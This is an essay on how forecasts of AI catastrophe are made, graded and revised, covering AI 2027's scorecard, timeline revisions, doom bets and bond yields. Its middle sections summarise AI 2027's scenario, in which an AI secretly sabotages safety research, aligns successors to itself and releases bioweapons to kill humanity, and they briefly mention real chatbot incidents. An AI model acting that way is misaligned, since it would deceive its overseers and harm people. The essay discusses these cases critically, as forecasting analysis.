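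People also interpret the same event differently. One sceptic said that the abilities might barely exist, and that finding them would make everyone work harder on safety. Some of the worried group would be reassured if evaluators caught the problem as early as 2030. Another question asked about two AI disasters, with the second killing more people than the first. The worried group's median risk after a yes was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the one-hour version. With 11 people in a group, either figure could be a fluke, but a question can't do much to settle an argument if people don't know whether a yes should raise or lower their estimate of the risk.

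Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side's case doesn't seem to be the obstacle. The disagreement is partly about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause one of a broader set of very bad outcomes, such as the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. But when they estimated the year by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A question that resolves in 2030 can do little to settle which estimate is closer.

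One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that if an argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough. That was reasonable in 2024, but it is weaker now that superforecasters have proved worse than experts at predicting AI progress. It still has some force because the worried group's case is a long chain of reasoning, and such chains often fail.

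### The case against using the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should ignore all these percentages. They identify three ways a forecaster could justify a number to someone who doubts it, and think none of them works for existential risk from AI.

A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting past cases, as insurers do for car accidents, where the exact group of drivers they use matters little. For AI extinction, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligence and lose control of it.

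A forecaster can also calculate from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can therefore estimate the rate of impacts too large and rare for anyone to have seen. Forecasters have no agreed theory like this for technological progress or how governments will behave.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. A good record on one kind of question gives little reason to trust that judgement on a very different kind. For example, we wouldn't believe someone who predicts elections very well if they announced that aliens would land within a year.

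Even without that problem, Narayanan and Kapoor argue, ordinary scoring can't detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. To be 95% sure that the accurate one would score better, you would need about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

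Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as people do in a tournament, most of the luck would cancel out, and on the same assumptions they would need about 100,000 questions with either score. If every question were about an event with less than a 1% chance, roughly 1,000 would be enough. That is still far more than the 172 questions in the tournament, so the conclusion holds for now.

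The conclusion also applies mainly to very small probabilities. A track record can't easily show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. Large exaggerations are easier to detect, because if a forecaster gives 20% to about 15 independent events and none of them happens, that counts heavily against the forecaster. For the worried group's 20%, the serious objection is that we don't have 15 comparable cases to check.

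Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They advised anyone using the estimates to prefer those of superforecasters to those of AI experts, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The 2025 results removed much of the basis for that advice.

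### Acting without a number

Molly Hickman, who worked on both the tournament's follow-up study and the forecasting site Metaculus, wrote the most direct reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and that governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and what range they mean. A reader of their essay similarly argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

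Any decision about a costly precaution implies a judgment about how much it would lower the probability of harm. Suppose a safety measure would cost $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion (both figures are invented). On cost alone, the measure is worth having if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the reduction would be smaller than that.

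Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two choices aren't symmetrical. They say a state that limits people's freedom must give them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess doesn't qualify. This is a fair principle about who has to make the case, and a government could apply it without using any probabilities. But it doesn't support their further claim that restrictions would make things worse, which needs evidence like any other forecast.

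Hickman also argues that numbers are useful for unusual events because people can update them and check them against each other. In December 2021, when *Foreign Policy* was writing that Moscow probably wouldn't invade Ukraine, forecasters on Metaculus gave an invasion a 34% chance. Their estimate was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion began. The example shows that people can forecast an event with few close precedents, but those forecasters had satellite pictures of troops and a deadline about a year away.

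Her other example unintentionally shows the benefit of using numbers. She imagines someone who puts AI existential risk at one in a million but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. These forecasts are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk implies an overall risk of at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the original forecast. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if she had written "negligible" and "more concerned" instead.

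Another reply is that rough numbers are good enough. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident of surviving would justify urgent research and precautions. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 study thought similarly. One said that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high".

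A threshold of 1% avoids the dispute between estimates of 1% and 25%, but Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about smaller numbers. If the true risk might be one in a million, the threshold doesn't help until someone can show whether the risk is above or below it, and no one can yet show that from a forecasting record.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests giving a lower and an upper bound on the risk instead of a single probability. For example, if a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces you haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. Looking at the hidden faces would close the gap. For AI, a forecaster might say that the evidence supports a risk of at least 0.1% and can't rule out 30%. A government can adopt a policy that makes sense at both ends of the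 range without settling the argument, but it has good reason to fund research first if the policy makes sense only at the high end.

A government needs to compare the risk with a policy to the risk without it, which a range for the overall risk does not fully provide. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this comparison is harder to make for AI than for asteroids or carbon emissions. Companies make their systems more controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean. The experts in the MIT study came closer than most to a useful comparison, because they estimated the risks both with and without new measures.

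## Grading a dated scenario as it unfolds: AI 2027

A forecaster can test a prediction of catastrophe early by dating each step that leads to it and checking the steps as they come due. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lays out a dated scenario that begins in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since graded the scenario's early predictions in public and changed their own dates several times.

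### What the scenario predicted

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, retold it in order in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents that can order a takeaway or edit a spreadsheet, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them |
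| Late 2025 | OpenBrain builds the biggest data centres ever and trains a model that is good at helping with AI research |
| Early 2026 | AI makes AI software improve 1.5 times as fast as humans alone could manage |
| Mid-2026 | China brings its AI projects together and puts a high priority on getting chips |
| Early 2027 | AI can do nearly all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model |
| Rest of 2027 | AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year, staff see signs that it is sabotaging safety work, and one of them leaks the evidence to the New York Times |

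A committee of officials and company staff then votes on whether to slow down, and in the "race" ending it votes to continue. The AI designs its successors to share its goals, and in 2028 robots begin building factories and more robots. The US and China agree to put a jointly designed AI in charge, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. In mid-2030 the AI decides that the remaining humans are in its way and releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities.

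In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI, which works. The authors thought this ending less likely. They also tried to write an ending in which making AI safe took much longer and people had enough time to do it, but they couldn't come up with a realistic version.

Lifland said that AI 2027 was meant to follow the most likely course on the big questions, with details that would probably be wrong. He gave the AI's exact goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Picking the most likely event for every month also wouldn't have worked. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any one month leaves it out, but it has a 63% chance of happening at least once over 33 months.

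### 2027 was the likeliest year, and probably too early

The title gives the authors' modal date, the single most likely year. Their median dates, by which they thought the event 50% likely to have happened, were later. An invented forecast shows how the two can differ:

| AI arrives in | Chance | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
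| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | |

In this distribution, 2027 is the most likely year for AI to arrive, but it has only a 20% chance, and the median arrival date is mid-2029.

When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote it to make it more readable, explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on it. They kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander and others on the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. The scenario's own website didn't include an explanation of the difference between mode and median until November 2025.

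### How the grading works

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published the first set of grades in February 2026. They began by turning statements into quantities that someone could look up, such as a test score or a company's revenue on a certain date. For each one they estimated a pace:

pace = time the scenario allowed for a change / time the change really took

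OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI took until October. Lifland put this growth at 44% of the scenario's pace.

They then averaged the paces and used the result to shift everything that hadn't happened yet:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario date − April 2025) / average pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on an average of about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence between the start and end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected companies to add chips and staff more slowly in later years, and adjusting for that moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

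The 65% depends heavily on how one averages. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* explains in a footnote that seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, and this gave between 58% and 66%. The choice makes a large difference to the dates, if the pace stays constant:

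| Average pace | All coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

They sensibly preferred categories because they were much less sure about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power than about how much of it companies would buy. They also chose the method that made their scenario look worse. But two honest graders using the same 15 numbers could disagree about the superintelligence date by a year and a half.

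By August the pace had apparently risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at roughly 70% to 90%. Some of the rise came from new data, such as very fast growth in AI companies' revenue. But they had also dropped the oldest predictions from the average, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which contained one of their worst misses. A fair comparison with February would need to use the same predictions both times.

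### Hits and misses

The worst of those early misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% at the time of writing to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. The revenue forecast was closer, at $18 billion a year against OpenAI's actual rate of about $20 billion by the end of 2025.

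AI 2027's grade on METR's time horizon (the length of software task that AI can complete, here with 80% reliability) is good or bad depending on which forecast is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a typical run of AI 2027's forecasting model that matched the scenario's dates, but at 66% of the pace of the curve published in April 2025, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had seen only the wrong curve, so 66% is the fairer grade for the public forecast, while 104% is more useful for judging the model.

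Their lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can measure directly. The grade was low mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, so the curve started lower, although its slope was about what they had expected.

The written predictions for 2025 mostly held up. Agents went on sale and struggled to find users, while coding agents caught on quickly. The leading company was zero to two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario. AI 2027 also predicted no more unprompted incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Its authors weren't sure whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode broke that prediction, because users had partly provoked it. They admitted that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. China's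 AI projects had not merged by mid-2026.

An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found the mid-2025 predictions running about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest to verify. They were also the least relevant to the catastrophe, because the scenario extends ordinary trends for its first two years, before AI begins to improve itself.

### titotal and the curve that reaches infinity

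The authors had supported the date with a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal took the model apart and concluded that it was "pretty bad". One of titotal's main targets was a version in which the time horizon doubles faster and faster. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for all the doublings together is

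4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + ... = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

Because each doubling on this curve takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years, and the time horizon reaches infinity around the end of 2028 wherever it starts. Even if the best AI of 2025 could do only tasks lasting a nanosecond, the curve would still have predicted superhuman coders before the end of 2029. The forecasters gave the curve roughly a 40% chance of being right. They did not treat the 10% as uncertain, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

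titotal accepted that a curve can break down eventually and still be a decent approximation for a few years. But then the authors needed good reasons for choosing this one, and titotal found the reasons thin. One was that, for a person, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. Another was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that if this was true, it would make real progress look *faster* than it was.

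Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it. He agreed with some points, promised to change the write-up and dropped the argument about release dates, but still disagreed about method. That month he released a revised model that dealt with some of the objections. In July he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one reason.

He had never fully trusted the original model. It gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own median was 2030 because he had left room for undiscovered mistakes. So the critique did more damage to the model than to the actual forecasts, which were partly judgement. But the model's impressive graphs were also part of why readers took the date seriously.

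### The dates since 2018

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists every median forecast the group could find from Kokotajlo and Lifland up to January 2026. The later rows of this table come from the group's 2026 updates. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, except where noted.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
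|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | About 2070 | No record |
| Early 2020 | AGI | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | AGI (for Lifland, "transformative AI") | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | AGI | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
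| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The automated coder is a lower bar than AGI. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Because the table switches between milestones, the move from December 2030 to mid-2028 in three months can exaggerate how much Kokotajlo's AGI forecast changed. His median for the automated coder was late 2029 in January. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved both milestones about a year and a half earlier because, they said, AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they had expected.

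The two oldest dates are also guesses. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and years later he and Lifland estimated that this forecast "maybe" meant a median of 2070.

### How newspapers moved the end of the world

Around the start of 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, several news outlets reported a delay in the predicted AI apocalypse. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The business magazine Inc. went further, with "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", and the Daily Mirror promised to reveal "exactly how long is left".

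The newspapers wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted human extinction in 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2027, and humanity dies three years later in one of its two endings. The newspapers replaced the arrival of superintelligence with extinction, and presented the most likely year as a confident prediction.

The reported "delay" was also partly an error. Several newspapers compared the old *modal* year, 2027, with the new model's output on *median* settings. Those settings were Lifland's, whose dates were years later, but the newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently, so the mistake was easy to make. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. That slip of about two and a half years deserved a news story, but comparing 2027 with the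 end of 2030 makes it look like nearly four.

### The model's failure in November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. A company has one when it would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

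Their main reason was a report by METR five days earlier, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.)

Less than three months earlier, their model had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%, even on Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive. If the later estimate is right, this was a bad miss. A rival model that had given that speed-up a 30% chance would now be favoured by more than seven to one. Their model underestimated the speed-up, whereas critics usually accuse these forecasters of expecting too much too soon. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the model had been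 wrong and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

They kept using the model even though its typical run was too slow to match METR's estimate. They discarded every simulated future that didn't match and took the new date from the rest, which gave a median of February 2027. The forecast therefore rests on a small fraction of the runs, and nobody knows whether those runs were fast for the right reasons. The simpler methods they tried gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because two of those methods extrapolated other figures from Anthropic, which were its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them and a chart of how much of their work it has automated.

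Much therefore depends on one report about one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, adds that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. She still calls the report the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included.

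At 1.4, the same 80% share would mean AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.3. That wouldn't have surprised many people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

The press now had the opposite story. Nine days after the update, the military news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The headline included neither a probability nor the condition about slowing down.

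### When is it honest to move a date?

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026. A sceptic could fairly have said that the forecast date was moving back as fast as time passed.

A forecaster who never revised a date would be ignoring new evidence. Revision becomes evasion when it makes the old forecast disappear. An honest forecaster keeps the old forecast where people can find it, explains what changed, and still accepts being graded at the original deadline. In February 2024 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of AGI within three years, so the deadline for that forecast is February 2027, regardless of what he has said since.

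The group does well on this, having published its old median forecasts, including embarrassing ones, with quotes and links. Its weak points are that it changed milestones, dropped some predictions from the August grades, and decided that month to forecast only what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. That last condition would give it an excuse if the dates slip again.

Forecast revisions can also be tested without knowing anyone's motives, by checking whether their direction was predictable. A rational forecaster can expect to revise a forecast but shouldn't know in which direction. If you say there is a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 and expect to say 40% next year, you already have a reason to say 40% now.

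A forecaster's median date for AGI moves later as time passes without AGI arriving, so grading should allow for a small shift. If you gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the coming year and it doesn't, your new median is your old 55th percentile. Kokotajlo can't have given AGI much chance of arriving in the last nine months of 2025, so this effect would explain a few months of his median's shift that year, but not two and a half years.

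Kokotajlo's recorded median has changed 11 times, if we follow whichever milestone he was forecasting. It moved earlier four times, then later four times, then earlier three times. Someone who always bet that his next change would be in the same direction as his last would have won eight of ten bets. Guessing by fair coin flip would do at least that well about 5% of the time. Lifland's median also changed 11 times, if a bare year counts as its midpoint, as in the group's own list. It moved earlier five times, then later twice, then earlier four times, so the same strategy would also have won eight of ten bets.

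Kokotajlo and colleagues subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They have revised their forecasts in both directions, but the long runs of revisions in the same direction suggest that each one was too small. This evidence is weak because there are few revisions, the milestones differ, and the two men work together and react to the same news. If the pattern is real, the group should already have moved its dates earlier, and readers should expect the next revision to do so again.

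Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about November. People inside the companies had been saying for months that progress was fast, and Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He argues that anyone who changed their mind a lot because of the report had already made a mistake. In April the group had noted that AI company researchers they respected expected automated research sooner than the group did, but had decided to give their view little weight.

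### What nobody has graded

All 15 of the numerical predictions in February were about AI progress and the money and computing power behind it, not whether AI would turn against people. A reader of the *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* post pointed out that benchmark scores are graded rigorously, while claims about alignment can't be graded until something goes seriously wrong.

Both endings of AI 2027 share the same events until the committee votes. Even if every prediction up to that point came true on the right day, that would not be evidence about whether humanity dies in 2030 or survives.

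People disagree strongly about what would follow the vote. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that the bioweapon attack is far from certain to work, because the scenario gives the AI powers years ahead of today's but leaves humans with roughly their current defences, which the same technology would have greatly improved. Lifland's answer on AXRP is that the bioweapon is only one possible method, and he thinks the method hardly affects the result because, by 2030 in the story, misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them. That reply works only if the defenders' AIs are misaligned too, which is the part of the scenario with the least evidence.

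Some of the missing tests could come soon. In the scenario, AI sabotages safety research in 2027, company staff notice, and one of them goes to the press. AI 2027 could specify now what would count as each of these events, and how much its estimated probability of a takeover would fall if a superhuman AI researcher arrived on schedule and none of them happened.

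## Rewarding honest forecasts of an event nobody could collect on

Kokotajlo and Lifland can gain or lose reputation through their forecasts of data centres and benchmark scores, but nobody would be left to credit them for correctly predicting extinction. Bets on extinction have the same problem, because nobody could collect the winnings.

### Why a market price would mean little

A prediction market sells shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents usually suggests that traders see roughly a 20% chance. Suppose a site sold shares on human extinction by the end of 2030. A "yes" share would be worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect. A "no" share would pay $1 in every future in which its owner was alive to spend it. Farid, who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, would do better to buy "no" at 99 cents than to hold the cash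 until 2031, and so would someone who gave 90%. The more people trade for profit, the closer the price of a "yes" share gets to zero, whatever they believe about the risk.

A distant deadline can also leave the price of extinction much too high. At 3% interest, a dollar due at the end of 2050 is worth about 49 cents today, so no investor would pay more than that for a "no" share, even if certain that humanity will survive. If a few enthusiasts held the price of extinction at 40%, "no" would cost 60 cents, and anyone who bought it to correct them would earn less than 3% a year, unless the site paid interest on stakes.

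Metaculus awards points, and Manifold, another forecasting site, mainly uses play money. Many of their users forecast for fun and may well answer questions about extinction honestly, but the scoring gives them no reason to. One Manifold question, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, avoids the problem by leaving extinction out. Users bet on whether Yudkowsky would then admit that he was wrong. He would have 24 months to say so unambiguously, and if every human dies in that time, the question resolves as "N/A", which cancels the bets. The price can therefore reflect Yudkowsky's willingness to recant, but not the chance that everyone will die.

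### Paying the pessimist first

*Betting on bad futures* explains a way to bet on an event nobody could collect on, which the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist today, and the pessimist pays back more if the world is still here on the agreed date. If the pessimist is right, they have had the use of the money until the world ended.

Yudkowsky made such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan in January 2017 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as surviving if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", and the terms rule out the excuse that we might be living in a simulation. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, although he probably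 could not collect.

Doubling in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, since 1.055¹³ is about 2. Caplan called the wager "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", because at that rate he could have doubled his money without betting against Yudkowsky.

So what does accepting the bet reveal about Yudkowsky's beliefs? Suppose he cares only about the money, and would otherwise treat $100 now as equal to $100 × (1 + i)¹³ in 2030. He gains from the bet if his probability of doom, p, satisfies

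p > 1 − (1 + i)¹³ / 2

If he doesn't mind waiting for money (i = 0), he should take it now only if he thinks doom is more likely than not. If he discounts future money at 3% a year, a 27% chance of doom is enough. At 6%, he should take the money even if he thinks there is no risk at all. An observer who doesn't know his discount rate therefore can't work out p, his probability of doom, from whether he takes the money.

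It is no easier to infer Caplan's forecast from his side of the bet. If he could have earned 3% a year elsewhere, his $100 would have grown to $147, so the bet is worth making if he thinks he has at least a 73% chance of being paid. Payment requires both that humanity survives and that Yudkowsky is willing to pay. Farid could take Caplan's side while thinking there was a 20% chance of doom, provided he trusted the borrower. One commenter pointed out that a borrower's beliefs may affect the risk of default, since someone who expects the world to end has less reason to stay solvent.

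Another commenter, the economist Scott Sumner, asked how the bet differed from any other loan. A mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. If a bank would have lent Yudkowsky $100 at 3% above inflation, that loan would have been a better bet on doom than Caplan's at every value of p.

Yudkowsky also made the bet because he wanted Caplan's luck on the side of human survival. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky commented under the announcement that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". The stake was also only $100, so people who cite the bet as proof that he expected doom by 2030 are reading too much into it.

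### Bets at 20% a year

Greg Colbourn, who wants headlines to give the year with a 10% chance of AGI, has borrowed on much worse terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 for an inflation-adjusted $500 if the world survives to January 2030. Because the sum doubles in under four years, Colbourn would be paying at least 19% a year in interest. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes an earlier €10,000 bet, running to the end of 2027, on which Colbourn would also owe double, or about 21% a year.

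Grilo published the calculation behind the bet. Money invested at 5% a year would have grown by a factor of 1.20 over the bet's 3.67 years, while full payment would double it. Grilo therefore needed to expect at least 60% of the payment, and thought Colbourn was reliable enough for that. Someone who saw a 35% chance of doom or default could have made the same bet.

These rates are probably stronger evidence of belief than Yudkowsky's 5.5%, but Colbourn's is high partly because he has no better lender. When a commenter on Grilo's post asked whether he could borrow more cheaply, Colbourn answered that he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10%, and that the rate might go above 15% and he might lose his collateral.

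Collateral would protect the optimist from default, but it would remove the pessimist's reason to bet. A pessimist who has to lock up $20,000 to receive $10,000 could instead spend $10,000 of that money without betting. These bets help only people who can borrow without collateral, so they will probably stay small.

Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and thinks they would if they took their views seriously. This is a fair challenge to someone who expects the end within three years, but a much weaker one to someone who gives a 10% chance within 30 years. That estimate implies a risk of about 0.35% a year, so they have reason to pay only about a third of a percentage point more in interest than someone who sees no danger. Even someone who puts the chance at 50% would risk a 50% chance of surviving with ruinous debts.

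A better test would be to ask the same person what interest rate they would pay on two loans, one due just before the date they fear and one due some years after it. Their creditworthiness and impatience would affect both rates, so most of the difference would come from what they expect to happen in between. Governments borrow for many periods every week, and some economists have tried to infer investors' expectations about AI from the rates governments pay.

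### Doom and the price of bonds

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects AI to transform the world soon, for good or ill, has less reason to save. If you will be dead, savings are useless, and if everyone will be fabulously rich, you might as well spend now while you are still comparatively poor. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise. The usual formula is the Ramsey rule:

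r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. ρ is how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% a year would lift the real rate from 3% to 31%.

The risk of extinction raises ρ, so each percentage point of annual hazard adds about a point to the interest rate. If investors believed there was a 50% chance of extinction within three years, short-term real rates would be about 23 points higher. If they believed the risk was 0.22% a year, as LEAP's rapid scenario implies, rates would be about a fifth of a point higher, which is too small to distinguish from the other influences on bonds.

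The 30-year real interest rate in the US was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest timelines, of zero to ten years. Either transformative AI was further off, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could make a lot of money.

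Their evidence linking interest rates to expected growth is stronger than their evidence linking rates to expected extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, published that November, used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of expected inflation in 89, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. For extinction, they had to rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people who expect to die young invest less in the future, but the people studied had a diagnosis or could see the disease around them. If Caplan is right that even committed pessimists don't borrow, worried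 investors might move interest rates less than the formula predicts.

The effect on real rates also depends on the kind of disaster. Chow and colleagues point out that economists expect a disaster with survivors to lower real rates, because people save as a precaution. A global catastrophe as LEAP defines it, which could leave nearly 90% of people alive, might therefore move rates in the opposite direction from extinction. A takeover without deaths could raise or lower them, depending on whether investors expected to keep their property.

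### Rates have risen, but why?

Real interest rates are much higher now than when Chow and colleagues wrote. The 10-year rate in the US rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.95% in December 2026, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). If fear of extinction caused the whole increase, it would imply an added extinction risk of about 1.35% a year, or 13% over ten years.

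Hardly anyone attributes rising interest rates to beliefs about the end of the world. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that investors mostly blamed heavy borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025, while the US government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. So AI may be raising interest rates because data centres are expensive, whatever investors believe about its dangers. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts even that explanation. Long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November, so Brooks blames government debt.

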